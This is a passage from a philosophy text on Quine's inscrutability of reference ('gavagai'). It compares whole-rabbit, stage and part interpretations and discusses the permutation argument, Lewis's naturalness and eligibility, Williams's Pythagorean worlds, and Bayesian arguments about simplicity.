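Williams's rules work less well for sentences about how long something took. For "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" to be true, it isn't enough that he was reading it at some moment yesterday, since he may not have finished, or that he finished it at some moment yesterday, since he may have read only the last page that day. The linguist James McCawley concluded that such sentences are about intervals, and that this one means John read the book over some interval yesterday.

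If John reads *War and Peace* from one in the morning to eleven at night, the whole-rabbit theory can let "reads *War and Peace*" be true of that segment of his life. The stage theory has no such segments in the extensions of its predicates. Its rule for predication also ignores the time, so John's noon stage is either in ext("reads *War and Peace*") or not. But it ought to be in the extension relative to the whole day and not relative to the morning, since he has read only half the book by the end of the morning.

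Williams repairs the stage theory by dividing its predicates into kind words and state words, and giving state words a separate extension for each interval. "Rabbit" can keep a single extension, so Quine's claim about the noun still holds. But the stage theory then has two rules for predication, as the whole-rabbit theory does, and loses its only advantage in simplicity. Metaphysicians who believe in stages may also object that the repair turns being red into a relation between a thing and a time, which they wanted to avoid. Williams answers that "red" could have the same extension for every interval.

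### Counting rabbits in a hutch

The compensating reading of "same" as Ct keeps the stage theory from putting infinitely many rabbits in the hutch. A further example makes it difficult to avoid reinterpreting "same" by counting stages only at a single moment. Flopsy spends Tuesday morning in the hutch and then dies. Mopsy comes into existence at midday and spends the afternoon there. On Wednesday, somebody can truly say that there were two rabbits in the hutch on Tuesday. Counting at any one moment gives at most one rabbit, and counting every stage gives infinitely many. Counting with Ct gives two, since no stage of Flopsy is a counterpart of any stage of Mopsy.

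Ct behaves differently from identity if a rabbit divides in two like an amoeba. Stages before the split are counterparts of the stages in both later branches, but stages in one branch are not counterparts of stages in the other. So "There is a rabbit in the hutch, and every rabbit in the hutch that day is the same as it" is true of an early stage, and "There are two different rabbits in the hutch that day" is true of a pair of later ones. Williams likes this result because counting rabbits is confusing in such a case anyway. A linguist might ask speakers about amoebas, but most speakers probably have no settled way of counting them over a period that includes a division.

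### The ear again

A defender of the part theory has to answer Evans's objection about "white rabbit" and Fodor's about "a rabbit and an ear". Williams approaches both through a problem for the stage theory. Thirty-five years ago, a sculptor made a statue called Goliath from a lump of clay already millions of years old. The statue and the clay now share a stage, so it is unclear how old that stage is. Following Sider, Williams says that the stage has two sets of counterparts. When we talk about the statue, Ct links the stage only to stages since the sculpting, and when we talk about the clay, Ct links it to stages going back millions of years. "Is exactly 35 years old" can therefore be true of the stage in the first conversation and false of it in the second.

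He then treats colors the same way:

- "White" is true of a dot ⇔ the thing made up of the dot and all its Cp-counterparts has a white outer surface.

Suppose a brown rabbit has a white foot, and there is a dot in that foot. When we are talking about rabbits, the dot's counterparts make up the whole brown animal, so "white rabbit" is false, but when we are talking about feet, they make up the foot, so "white foot" is true. The rule works for houses too. It improves on Hookway's rule, which needed a separate clause for each kind of thing. "White" now has one rule and the variation is in Cp, which might itself follow a general pattern, "is part of the same so-and-so as". However, the interpreter has to mention whole rabbits and whole feet to explain that pattern.

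Fodor's example is harder because it contains no adjective. Any dot in a rabbit's ear seems to make "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" true. Williams's best suggestion is to make the nouns depend on Cp as well, so that "rabbit" is true of a dot only if the dot and its counterparts make up a rabbit.

| What Cp links | "It is a rabbit" | "It is an ear" | "It is both a rabbit and an ear" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
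| parts of the same rabbit throughout | true | false | false |
| parts of the same ear throughout | false | true | false |
| parts of the same rabbit for "rabbit", then parts of the same ear for "ear" | true | true | true (wrong) |

The speaker's refusal makes sense only if Cp cannot change partway through the sentence. But the stage theory requires such changes. "Goliath is exactly 35 years old and Lump is millions of years old" is true, where "Lump" names the clay, and both halves hold only if Ct changes between them. If "lump of clay" can bring about the change, it is hard to see why "ear" cannot. Williams calls this the outstanding challenge for the part theory.

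Without an answer, the part theorist has to accept some strange sentences as true. Suppose somebody tugs the white ear of a mostly black rabbit and says, "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit." We would hear a pun, in which "this" refers to the ear and "it" to the animal. According to the part theory, the speaker has correctly described a single thing. So Fodor's test still counts heavily against the part theory, even after Williams's best defense of it.

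Williams thinks the stage theory faces no similar problem, since "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay" sounds fine. But whether such sentences sound fine depends on the speaker. Richard imagines people who distinguish a rabbit from its body and would reject "A is a rabbit and A is a rabbit body". He says that interpreting them in terms of stages would require making "rabbit" ambiguous, but that some ambiguity is unavoidable because they already believe two objects are in one place. The ambiguity seems avoidable, though, because an ordinary interpreter can say that "rabbit" and "rabbit body" are true of different lasting objects, and give each expression one meaning. Speakers who firmly distinguished rabbits from their bodies would therefore be some evidence against the stage reading, but an interpreter has no such evidence if the speakers are happy to call a statue a lump of clay.

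### Adding up the costs

Williams calls the need for additional primitives one of the most striking differences between the theories. Besides Ct and Cp, he uses a relation Cm, which links a thing to its counterparts in other possible worlds and helps explain what "might have been" means.

| | Whole rabbits | Stages | Dots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linking relations | Cm | Cm and Ct | Cm, Ct and Cp |
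| Truth relative to | world and time | world and time | world, time and place |
| Sorts of predicate | two | one at first, two after the repair for intervals | one as stated |
| Predicates that depend on which linking relation is in force | a few, such as "is essentially a statue" | also a few about history, such as "is 35 years old" | nearly all |

The whole-rabbit theory is more complex than it looks in the first row, because its rule for state words uses the notion of a thing's stage at a time, which is not listed among the linking relations. With that notion and whole rabbits, one can define Ct for rabbits by calling two stages counterparts if they are stages of the same rabbit. Conversely, someone who starts with Ct can define a whole rabbit as everything linked to a given rabbit stage. The two theories seem to differ mainly in which notion they take as basic. The part theory is more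 complex than either on any reasonable count, because it adds a third relation and makes almost every predicate depend on the conversation.

Evans complained that Quine had overlooked simplicity as a constraint on theories of meaning. He also thought that a predicate should be true of objects whose boundaries its users are sensitive to, but Williams suggests that Evans regarded this as a consequence of the demand for simplicity. The comparison supports Evans against the part theory. It gives him much less support against the stage theory, where he needs it more because Fodor's test has already damaged the part theory.

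Quine took some account of simplicity. As Calvo Garzon explains, he agreed that we should use the standard manual of translation but regarded this as a matter of convenience. Evans replied that a translator can settle for convenience, but a theory of meaning should describe abilities that speakers really have. In a later paper, Evans compared a theory with a rule for each sentence of a small language and a shorter one with a rule for each word, much as Williams later did with his toy language. Suppose a stroke leaves a speaker unable to understand the sentence "Fa". If she still understands all the other sentences, she was probably following the longer theory. If she has also lost every other sentence containing "F" or "a", the shorter theory describes her better.

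Evans's test makes simplicity an empirical matter. If people who learned "white" from houses and paper understood "white rabbit" straight away, that would count against Hookway's rule for the word. But the test measures how many separate abilities a speaker has, and provides little evidence about which objects the words are true of. The whole-rabbit theory and the stage theory each have one entry for "rabbit" and one treatment of "was", so it is hard to think of a pattern of learning or forgetting that would fit one theory and not the other.

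Although Wright rejected Evans's argument about tense, he too thought that Quine could not accept complicated schemes. In a passage that Calvo Garzon quotes, he grants that where there are independent facts, the more complex of two theories may be the one that fits them. But Quine denies that there are such facts about meaning, and in that case, Wright says, "the methodologically best theory ought to be reckoned true just on that account". Calvo Garzon objects that this argument undermines its own premise that there are no independent facts about meaning. If the simpler theory is true, anyone who prefers the complicated one is mistaken, and a subject in which disagreement always involves a mistake seems to have independent facts after all.

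Calvo Garzon also proposes a rival whose rules have the same form as the ordinary ones. He takes "rabbit" to be true of any undetached part that makes up 99% of a rabbit, including 99% of its surface. If speakers call a rabbit white when at least 99% of its surface is white, then some such part is white all over exactly when they would say "white rabbit". A white foot on a brown rabbit is too small a part to count. The proposal also passes Fodor's test, because nothing is both 99% of a rabbit and 99% of its ear.

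The proposal does less well with small parts. Every rabbit has a 99% part that leaves out its left eye, so under this interpretation "There is a rabbit here with no left eye" should be true whenever a rabbit is present. The interpreter could avoid this by taking "has a left eye" to mean "is part of something with a left eye", but the proposal would then lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

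### Explaining what speakers do

A theory of meaning might also have to help explain people's behavior. Davidson had assumed that if one theory of a speaker's language fits all the evidence, so does any theory made from it by systematically exchanging the things its words refer to. Jackman rejects this assumption in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*. Such exchanges keep the same sentences true, but an interpreter also uses the theory to say what the speaker believes, wants and sees, and after many exchanges those descriptions no longer make sense.

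Jackman's example is an exact duplicate of our universe, in which everything happens just as it does here. Whatever is true of Paris is true of its duplicate, so an interpreter could take all our words to refer to things on the duplicate Earth without making any true sentence false. Suppose a man walks into a room, sees a cat on a mat, and says that a cat is on the mat. On the odd interpretation, he has commented on a room in another universe. We could make sense of his remark by giving him a belief about that other room, but then the belief itself needs explaining. We could explain it by saying that he saw the other cat, but we have no account of how he could have seen it.

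Davidson held that an interpreter could reinterpret causation along with everything else. Jackman answers that causation matters here because we use it to make sense of people, so a reinterpreted notion is acceptable only if it still lets us do so. He concludes that there is much less inscrutability of reference than Davidson thought, though he concedes that some cases may remain.

"Gavagai" may well be one of them. The other universe has no effect on the man in the room, whereas a rabbit stage is in front of the speaker and reflects light into his eyes. If he chases a rabbit because he wants to eat it, a stage interpreter can say that he is pursuing a series of linked stages and hopes to eat a later one. This explanation is clumsy, but it can still account for his perception.

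Jackman has another argument that might apply more widely. Quine warned linguists not to mistake their preference for ordinary readings for a law about how people speak. Jackman replies that if a speaker means whatever the best interpretation assigns to his words, then interpreters' dissatisfaction with the odd readings matters. This works well against the duplicate universe, which nobody would seriously propose as the subject of our conversations. It works less well against stages, since Sider and Hawley have thought carefully about ordinary objects and concluded that they are stages.

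## Measuring the simplicity of an interpretation

Jackman's odd interpretation needed a second universe, but an interpreter can construct a similar one by exchanging two things in this universe. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, exchanges the Taj Mahal with a man called Billy. "Billy" now refers to the Taj Mahal, "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy, and every other name keeps its usual reference. With only that change, "Billy snores" would become false, because buildings don't snore. So the interpreter also makes "snores" true of the Taj Mahal and false of Billy, and adjusts every other predicate in the same way. The result is absurd, but it fits the sentences that speakers accept and reject exactly as well as the ordinary interpretation does. This is the permutation argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous.

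### Why every sentence keeps its truth value

The function s swaps Billy and the Taj Mahal and maps everything else to itself. The new interpretation has two rules.

- A name that ordinarily refers to a now refers to s(a).
- A predicate is now true of x if and only if it is ordinarily true of s(x).

Take any name n, which ordinarily refers to a, and any predicate F.

1. "n is F" is true on the new interpretation ⇔ F is now true of s(a).
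2. F is now true of s(a) ⇔ F is ordinarily true of s(s(a)).
3. s(s(a)) is a, because exchanging two things twice puts them back.
4. So "n is F" is true on the new interpretation ⇔ F is ordinarily true of a ⇔ "n is F" is true on the ordinary interpretation.

A sentence built with "not" or "and" keeps its truth value, because that depends only on the truth of its parts, which hasn't changed. "Something snores" keeps its truth value too, since the new "snores" is true of as many things as the old one. The interpreter could also permute all the objects in her interpretation at once, as long as she adjusts the predicates to compensate.

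Permuting referents preserves truth conditions as well as truth values. In *Radical parochialism about reference*, Gamester and Williams (2022) swap Boris Johnson with a toothbrush in assigning referents. On their scheme, "Boris Johnson is a Tory" is true if and only if whatever swapped places with Johnson swapped places with a Tory, which is the case exactly when Johnson is a Tory.

Fodor's compatibility test doesn't rule out the new interpretation. A speaker will refuse to call Billy "a man and a building", but that description is false of Billy on the new interpretation too. The presumptions of homogeneity and univocality also give little reason to reject it, because Billy and the Taj Mahal are both lasting physical objects and each predicate has a single rule that covers all its uses. An interpreter who values simplicity will want to reject these rules because they look needlessly complicated,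 but to do so she needs a way to measure how complicated they are.

### Why counting symbols is not enough

The obvious method is to write out both interpretations and see which is longer. Consider a language with two names, "Billy" and "Taj Mahal", and two predicates, "snores" and "is marble". Suppose Billy snores and the Taj Mahal doesn't. On the ordinary interpretation, "snores" is true of x if x snores. On the rival interpretation, it is true of x if x snores and is not Billy, or x is the Taj Mahal. The second rule contains three connectives ("and", "not" and "or") that the first lacks. The rival rule for "is marble" adds three more.

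An interpreter's own language might have different basic words. Her word "snorgs" is true of the Taj Mahal and of everyone who snores except Billy. Her word "marblish" is true of Billy and of everything marble except the Taj Mahal. She can state the new interpretation by saying that "snores" is true of x if x snorgs, but to state the ordinary one she has to say that "snores" is true of x if x snorgs and is not the Taj Mahal, or x is Billy.

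| Basic words of the interpreter's language | Connectives in the ordinary interpretation | Connectives in the new interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "snores", "is marble" | 0 | 6 |
| "snorgs", "is marblish" | 6 | 0 |

The order of the two interpretations by simplicity has reversed, although nothing about the speaker has changed. In *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, Williams (2010) imagines a dispute of this kind between Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy measures length in a language with words for the basic properties of physics, while Cate uses a language whose words stand for rearranged counterparts of those properties. Although they agree about when every sentence is true, they disagree about what every name refers to. Sandy can't settle the dispute by counting symbols, because Cate's count is just as accurate in her own language.

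A suitable choice of vocabulary can make any theory extremely short. Lewis's example is a predicate F that applies to things exactly when a certain theory is true. Someone with this predicate can replace the whole theory with "Something is F". Williams notes the possible reply that hardly anything follows from this sentence by logic alone, which makes it a poor theory if a good theory has to let us derive predictions. But the reply doesn't help against "snorgs", since Cate can derive as much from her theory as Sandy can from hers.

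The same problem arises in physics. Gamester and Williams describe a property called "shadow-mass". A region of space has a given shadow-mass if something with that mass was there exactly five minutes earlier. If shadow-force and the other shadow-properties are defined similarly, the laws of shadow-physics look just like the ordinary laws, and someone who knew the definitions could use them to predict where things will go. Shadow-physics can therefore be stated as briefly as ordinary physics. If it is a worse theory, that must be because shadow-mass is a worse property to build a theory on. The number of primitives in the stage and part theories also depends on which notions we allow as primitive.

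### Lewis's remedy

Lewis's solution was to fix the vocabulary before counting. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of which ones a language has words for. Being green is more natural than being grue, which means being green before a certain date and blue after it. Having a certain electric charge is more natural than either. The perfectly natural properties are the basic ones in the world, and Lewis expected physics to discover them. To compare two theories, we write both using only predicates for perfectly natural properties and a fixed stock of logical words, and see which is shorter. Introducing "snorgs" or "F" no longer makes a theory shorter, because their meanings have to be spelled out in this vocabulary.

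Other properties get their degree of naturalness from the length of their definitions. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram were both perfectly natural, having both would need a definition with one "and", so we could give it a degree of 1. Higher degrees mean that a property is less natural. Lewis says that it takes long chains of definition to reach "the moderately elite classes of cats and pencils and puddles", and far longer ones to reach the really odd classes. He uses this measure for a property's eligibility, which is how well suited it is to be meant. We can score a whole interpretation by adding up the scores of the properties it assigns to words.

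By this measure, the ordinary interpretation is simpler in the case of Billy and the Taj Mahal. Suppose it takes a million symbols to define snoring in terms of particles. The ordinary rule for "snores" is then a million symbols long. The new rule is slightly longer, because it has to define snoring and then describe the exchange. It also has to describe Billy and the Taj Mahal in physical terms, since physics has no names for them. The difference is small compared with the length of either interpretation.

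The remedy also helps with a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Some numbers are so large that nobody has ever added them, so everything people have done with "plus" fits both addition and a function that matches addition for smaller numbers but always gives 5 for these large ones. Addition has the shorter definition, so the remedy favors it. The remedy also makes sense of how we describe past mistakes. People used to think that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on who is measuring. An interpreter could probably find some contrived relation that made most of what they said true, but Williams points out that we would rather say they were talking about simultaneity and were wrong about it.

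### Eligibility as a kind of simplicity

By comparing interpretations with laws of nature, Williams argues in the 2005 paper that the rule telling interpreters to prefer natural properties follows from three things Lewis already believed. Without this argument, the rule might look like something Lewis invented just to rule out the Taj Mahal interpretation.

A complete theory of particles could be extended with a law about what an atom would do if it traveled faster than light. No atom ever does, so everything that happens fits both the original theory and the extended one. Lewis held that the laws are whatever the best theory of events says they are, where the best theory has the best combination of fit, strength and simplicity. Unlike some philosophers, he didn't believe in a further fact about the laws that makes one of the two theories correct. The extra law makes the extended theory longer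 without helping it to predict anything that happens, so on his view the original theory is correct.

Williams applies the same reasoning to a speaker's language.

1. The correct interpretation is the best theory of the facts about the speaker's sentences.
2. Fitting those facts is only one of the things that make a theory good, and simplicity is another.
3. We measure a theory's simplicity by its length when we write it in terms of perfectly natural properties.

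An interpretation of English normally includes a rule that "is an atom" is true of atoms and nothing else. To measure the interpretation's length properly, we have to replace "atoms" in this rule with a definition in basic terms. A word that stands for an unnatural property needs a long definition, which makes the whole interpretation longer. So an interpreter who chooses the simplest interpretation will favor natural properties without needing a separate rule to do so.

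Lewis might not have accepted all of this. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud is persuaded by Wolfgang Schwarz's argument that Lewis offered the proposal only to people who shared certain assumptions with Putnam, and that in Lewis's own theory naturalness mainly helps to settle what a person believes and wants.

The derivation also doesn't guarantee the right result. Someone who makes a new interpretation by rearranging the ordinary one has to describe the ordinary one first, so her description will be longer. But there might be a shorter description that she hasn't thought of. In Jackman's duplicate universe, for example, if everything changes places with its duplicate, "city" is still true of the same things, because the duplicate of a city is a city. The predicates don't need adjusting, so they are exactly as eligible as before. Williams isn't very worried by symmetrical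 cases like this one, because our universe probably isn't symmetrical. He is more worried about interpretations that don't start from the ordinary one.

### When numbers beat rabbits

Williams directs his main objection at global descriptivism, a simple theory of interpretation that Lewis discussed. On this theory, the interpreter collects every sentence speakers find too obvious to question, and the correct interpretation is the best one that makes those sentences true.

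The logician Leon Henkin proved that any consistent set of sentences (in a standard logical language) has some interpretation that makes all of them true. Williams illustrates how to construct one with two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We introduce a name for an example of each, say "Fido" and "Betsy", so that "Fido is a dog" is true and "Betsy is a dog" is false. Then we let "Fido" refer to 0 and "Betsy" refer to 1, and let "dog" be true only of 0. Both original sentences are now true, though neither is about animals.

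The same method works for everything a community finds obvious, provided it is consistent. If it also doesn't require there to be infinitely many things, there is an interpretation on which the community's words are all about the whole numbers below some limit. Each predicate is true of finitely many numbers, so we could list them. The complete list might be extremely long, but it has a definite length, which Williams calls m and which doesn't depend on what the world is made of.

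The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on which particles are the smallest. If quarks are the smallest, we have to define "rabbit" in terms of quarks. In a world where quarks consist of smaller particles, but everything from the quarks up is the same as here, the perfectly natural properties belong to the smaller particles, so the definition of "rabbit" has to go down another layer. There could be further layers below that one.

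Suppose m is 1,000, the ordinary interpretation takes 400 connectives when quarks are basic, and each new layer doubles its length. With one extra layer, it takes 800 connectives and is still simpler than the interpretation about numbers. With two, it takes 1,600, and the interpretation about numbers is simpler. Enough layers will produce this result however large m is. A simple language makes this easier, since having fewer words and fewer things to talk about shortens the list.

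Williams calls these worlds Pythagorean, after the ancient philosophers who thought that everything is number. Their inhabitants behave just as we do, and chase and feed rabbits that look just like ours. Yet by Lewis's measure, the ordinary interpretation of their word "rabbit" is wrong. (Williams doesn't claim that the interpretation about numbers is the simplest of all, only that it beats the ordinary one, so whatever wins will be at least as simple and very strange.)

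He sees three problems with this. First, particles far too small to make any difference to people's lives could change what their words refer to. Second, our own world might be Pythagorean, because both lengths are enormous and we have no idea which is greater. Third, even if our world isn't Pythagorean, we don't know that, so we don't know what any of our words refer to. The last problem is especially bad for Lewis, because one reason to resist the permutation argument was to protect our knowledge of what we are talking about.

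The argument depends on how little evidence global descriptivism gives the interpreter. Lewis's more developed theory starts by pairing sentences with truth conditions, and a plain list of numbers would make "Billy snores" true or false regardless of whether Billy snores. Williams leaves open whether a more elaborate version of the argument would work against that theory. The assumption about infinity also matters, because anyone who finds it obvious that there is no largest number already accepts infinitely many things. Williams therefore has to imagine a more cautious community. But the objection to Lewis's measure of simplicity seems right even if these replies succeed. It would be odd if a theory of what "rabbit" means became more complicated because physicists found something inside quarks.

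### Three ways to change the measure

In the 2010 paper, Williams looks for a better vocabulary in which to measure length, and considers three repairs.

One option is to allow perfectly natural properties at higher levels, such as those of chemistry and biology. If being a rabbit, or something close to it, is already natural, extra layers below the quarks would make no difference to the definition of "rabbit". But this requires many more basic properties than Lewis wanted, and we would still have to define "shoe" and "string" somehow. And if every science has its own natural properties, the study of meaning might too, and reference itself might be one of them. That would defeat the purpose of a theory that tries to explain reference in other terms.

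Another repair is to give up on definitions and treat "more natural than" as a basic notion, so that green is simply more natural than grue. But an interpreter has to compare whole interpretations, and a ranking of properties doesn't give her a way to do that. Williams gives an example with three words and three interpretations, A, B and C.

| Word | Most natural | Next | Least natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
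| "rock" | A's choice | B's choice | C's choice |
| "tree" | B's choice | C's choice | A's choice |
| "human" | C's choice | A's choice | B's choice |

A does better than B on two words out of three, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so none of them beats both of the others. Lengths of definitions avoided this problem because we could add them up.

Williams prefers the third repair, measuring length in an ordinary language such as English. "Rabbit" then adds very little length, and subatomic particles don't matter. But this gives English too much influence. Imagine people whose color word covers roughly what "green" does but extends further into blue and stops short of the yellower greens. English has a short word for green but no short description of their color, so the measure favors interpreting their word as "green", even though this fits their use less well.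 Williams suggests starting with English, adding words for all the similar colors, and removing words for meaning and reference, along with any that rest on confusions. He accepts that the result is somewhat arbitrary, since whether "spork" gets a short entry, for example, depends on whether we start with the English of 1900 or of 2000.

### Measuring in the speaker's own concepts

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2020) switched from measuring simplicity in the interpreter's language to measuring it in the speaker's language of thought. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, explains that the simplest interpretation of a person's public language is now the one with the shortest description in the basic terms of that person's language of thought. Crazy Cate's vocabulary doesn't matter unless the speaker thinks in it, and neither do layers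 of particles that the speaker has no concept of.

This only works if something else settles what the speaker's thoughts are about. Williams (2021), a short summary of the book with the same title, *The Metaphysics of Representation*, describes the theory in three stages. Perceptions and intentions get their content from their biological functions, much as a thermostat's sensor represents temperature because its function is to respond to it. The correct interpretation of beliefs and desires is the one that makes the person most rational, given those perceptions and intentions. Public language gets its content from beliefs, through conventions about when to say what. Simplicity matters at this last stage, where the interpreter needs a theory that also covers sentences nobody has ever said.

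Natural properties are still easier to refer to on this theory, but Williams no longer assumes this. He thinks it follows from facts about how human minds work and what it is rational for humans to believe.

Gamester and Williams show how to exclude a rearranged interpretation by appealing to reasons, without measuring length. Sally eats a sandwich because she believes that it is delicious, and its being delicious is a reason to eat it. On a rearranged interpretation of her thoughts, she believes that whatever changed places with the sandwich has changed places with something delicious. The two beliefs are true in the same circumstances, but only the first gives her a reason to eat anything. The rearranged interpretation is therefore worse if we ascribe beliefs partly to explain why people act, but just as good if we only want to predict what Sally will do, because both interpretations predict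 that she will eat the sandwich.

Pautz points out that the new measure also has a gap. Williams admits that having a language of thought is a contingent feature of human beings. So someone could speak a public language with systematic meanings but have no language of thought. If simplicity means length in a language of thought, it isn't clear what simplicity means for this speaker.

The measure also postpones the question about "gavagai". It is simplest to take the word to be true of whatever the speaker's single inner symbol is true of, which could be rabbits or rabbit stages. What the symbol is true of depends on what would make the speaker most rational. But someone who believes that a rabbit stage is in front of him, and that it has linked stages worth catching, doesn't seem to be reasoning badly.

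### What natural properties leave open

Sud argues that even if natural properties settle what predicates refer to, "there is" could still mean something bizarre. He supposes that our language cannot express a certain property. He then gives "there is" a meaning that works normally with every other property but produces the claim that monkeys fly when combined with this one. None of our sentences combines "there is" with the inexpressible property, so every sentence keeps its truth conditions and every predicate keeps its natural property.

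In a second result, he uses the same sort of trick to reinterpret a predicate that can't be true of anything, such as "non-self-identical". He assigns it a perfectly natural property that nothing in our world has, then adjusts the logical words to leave all sentences as they were. He concludes that anyone who relies on naturalness to fix reference should extend it to logical words, as Ted Sider does for other reasons.

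An interpreter who measures the length of the whole theory will find that Sud's "there is" needs an extra clause for the exception, but only if they write the theory using the ordinary "there is". Lewis's method already required a fixed stock of logical words, and Sud's examples show how much the measurement depends on choosing the right ones.

Koslicki, in *Mereological Sums and Singular Terms*, raises a different objection, which applies directly to rabbits. Lewis believed that any things, however scattered, make up a further thing. The front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, for instance, make up a trout-turkey. So he needed to explain why we refer to cats rather than to the countless odd objects that overlap them. He compared a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped portion of air and dust that is always a few steps behind him. The density of matter and the mixture of chemical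 elements change abruptly at Bruce's edges, but not at the edges of the other object. Lewis thought this made Bruce a much better candidate for a name to refer to.

Koslicki agrees that words like "cat" apply to things with clear boundaries, but doubts that natural properties can determine where those boundaries lie. She imagines a world with only four kinds of atoms, earth, air, fire and water, in which a cat is anything with two parts earth, two parts air, three parts fire and one part water. If we start with eight atoms in those proportions and replace one earth atom with another earth atom nearby, the new collection also fits the definition, and so do a great many others in the same place. We can use the definition to tell that there is cat here, much as we can use "H₂O" to tell that there is water here, but not to tell where one cat stops and another starts.

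Evans's argument depends on this information. If a few drops of red ink fall into a swimming pool, people will agree to "Red water?", although nobody can say which body of water is red. If "rabbit" worked like "water", they should also agree to "White rabbit?" when several brown rabbits huddle with their white tails together, but they don't. Koslicki concludes that we should believe in fewer objects than Lewis did, and require an object's parts to have the right structure.

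Lewis could reply that her definition of a cat is too short. He might add the condition that a cat is never part of something larger that also fits the definition, which would exclude a cat's tail. But two cats asleep in a heap have the same proportions as one, so the heap would count as a single cat. A better definition would have to say what makes something one living animal. Many candidates for each cat would remain, differing by a few atoms, and Lewis accepted that nobody has decided among them. This indecision isn't a problem in Evans's example, because all the candidates for a brown rabbit with a white tail are brown with a white tail.

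The reason to choose the longer definition, though, is that it fits what speakers say about white rabbits. Its length makes it less eligible, so a preference for short definitions counts against it. Koslicki therefore seems right that naturalness alone doesn't determine the boundaries, but an interpreter who also has Evans's evidence can draw them without giving up Lewis's objects.

She has no such evidence against rabbit stages, which pass Evans's test. Lewis's remark about Bruce suggests one point against them. A rabbit stage at noon has a sharp edge where the fur meets the air, but nothing changes abruptly between noon and the next moment. Length of definition might favor either stages or whole rabbits, depending on which is easier to define first, and nobody has written out either definition in physical terms.

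## Why simplicity should count as a reason

Even if philosophers agreed on how to measure simplicity, and the ordinary interpretation of "gavagai" came out simpler than its rivals, an interpreter could still ask why being simpler makes it more likely to be right. A map that shows a straight road is simpler than one that shows a winding road, but this is no reason to expect the road to be straight.

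The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two principles that people often confuse. The methodological principle is that it is rational to adopt the simpler theory as a working theory, and the epistemic principle is that it is rational to believe it. A linguist who writes "rabbit" in her notebook because that guess is the easiest to test needs only the methodological principle, but she needs the epistemic one to conclude that the speaker really means rabbit. Richard Swinburne thinks the epistemic principle is basic and that we know it a priori, without relying on experience. Philosophers have offered more specific answers for interpretation. Lewis makes simplicity part of what it is for an interpretation to be correct. Others treat it as evidence, because human learners favor simple meanings. For Quine and Davidson, choosing the simplest of several schemes of reference that work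 equally well is only a convenience.

### How much work the presumption does

Some arithmetic helps to separate these answers. Let U be the uniform reading, on which "rabbit" and "ear" are both true of lasting things, and let M be the mixed reading, on which "rabbit" is true of lasting rabbit parts and "ear" of momentary ear stages. An interpreter who presumes uniformity might start by giving U a probability of 0.8 and M a probability of 0.2. Bayes's theorem tells her how to revise these after an observation E:

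P(M | E) / P(U | E) = P(M) / P(U) × P(E | M) / P(E | U)

The last fraction compares how strongly the two readings led her to expect E. Suppose E is the speaker's refusal to call anything "a rabbit and an ear", and each reading gave it a probability of 0.95. The fraction is then 1, and U stays at 0.8, even after a thousand such refusals. If she cites those refusals as support for U over M, she is relying entirely on the presumption she started with.

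Now suppose the speaker takes a verb that she has heard applied only to flashes and thunderclaps and applies it to an ear. She thinks this use had a probability of 0.5 under M but only 0.05 under U, where it would have to be an idiom or a slip.

- For M: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- For U: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.
- So M now has a probability of 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.71.

A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise it to 0.96. Hearing the same idiom twice would not count. The presumption here is an ordinary prior probability. It gives the interpreter a starting point, and a small amount of evidence can overturn it.

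A defender of M can protect it by adding compensating conditions until it predicts exactly what U predicts. The last fraction is then 1 for every possible observation, so if the interpreter's 0.8 was a mistake, nothing the speaker does will correct it.

Some of the advantage of simpler readings comes from evidence rather than from the prior. Suppose the interpreter has learned ten adjectives by hearing them used of rabbits. On U, she expects each to apply to ears in the same way. On M, each adjective needs a separate condition for ears, which she thinks has an even chance of matching the one for rabbits. If all ten match, the probability of this on M was only 1 in 1,024, and the odds on U rise from 4:1 to 4,096:1. The odds are the same if a defender of M says she had the matching version in mind all along, because that was one of 1,024 versions, and if they shared the 0.2 equally, it started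 with a probability of about 0.0002. To avoid this result, the defender must give a general rule from which the matches follow. Someone who reads every noun in terms of stages has such a rule, so this argument does little against that reading.

### Simplicity as part of being correct

Lewis argues in *New Work* that a person's evidence and behavior are compatible with very different interpretations of his thoughts. Lewis represents the person's beliefs by a function C, which assigns a probability to each possible world, and his desires by a function V, which assigns each world a degree of desirability. Two worlds are equivalent if the person has the same evidence and does the same things in both. If an interpreter swaps the values of C and V between equivalent worlds, the new interpretation will make sense of exactly the same actions as the old one.

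*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) gives the example of Mary, who orders a mushroom soup. She might want an ordinary soup, or one that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. Here is the exchange with some invented numbers.

| If Mary orders | Ordinary: probability | Ordinary: desirability | Exchanged: probability | Exchanged: desirability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
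| the soup stays soup | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −50 |
| it becomes a kangaroo when nobody looks | 0.1 | −50 | 0.9 | 10 |

Ordering has an expected value of 4 on both interpretations. If ordering nothing is worth 0, both predict that she will order the soup.

Lewis rules out the second interpretation by requiring interpreters to be charitable, which includes presuming that people think about fairly natural properties. He calls this presumption a "constitutive constraint", and denies that it is a psychological discovery about people or something interpreters boldly assume without evidence. A state's being a desire for ordinary soup consists in its being classified that way in the best interpretation of Mary, much as a regularity's being a law of nature consists in its being included in the best system of the world.

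*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) points out that if the correct theory of a language is the one our standards for theories would select, it is no mystery that applying those standards, including simplicity, leads us to it. Williams credits Paul Boghossian with noticing that this advantage helps a theorist who is studying other people's words, but not ordinary speakers, who don't find out what they mean by comparing theories.

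On Lewis's view, if U and M fit every fact about the speaker equally well and U is simpler, then U is correct and should have a probability of 1 rather than 0.8. An interpreter who still gives M some probability must be unsure whether the two fit equally well or which is simpler.

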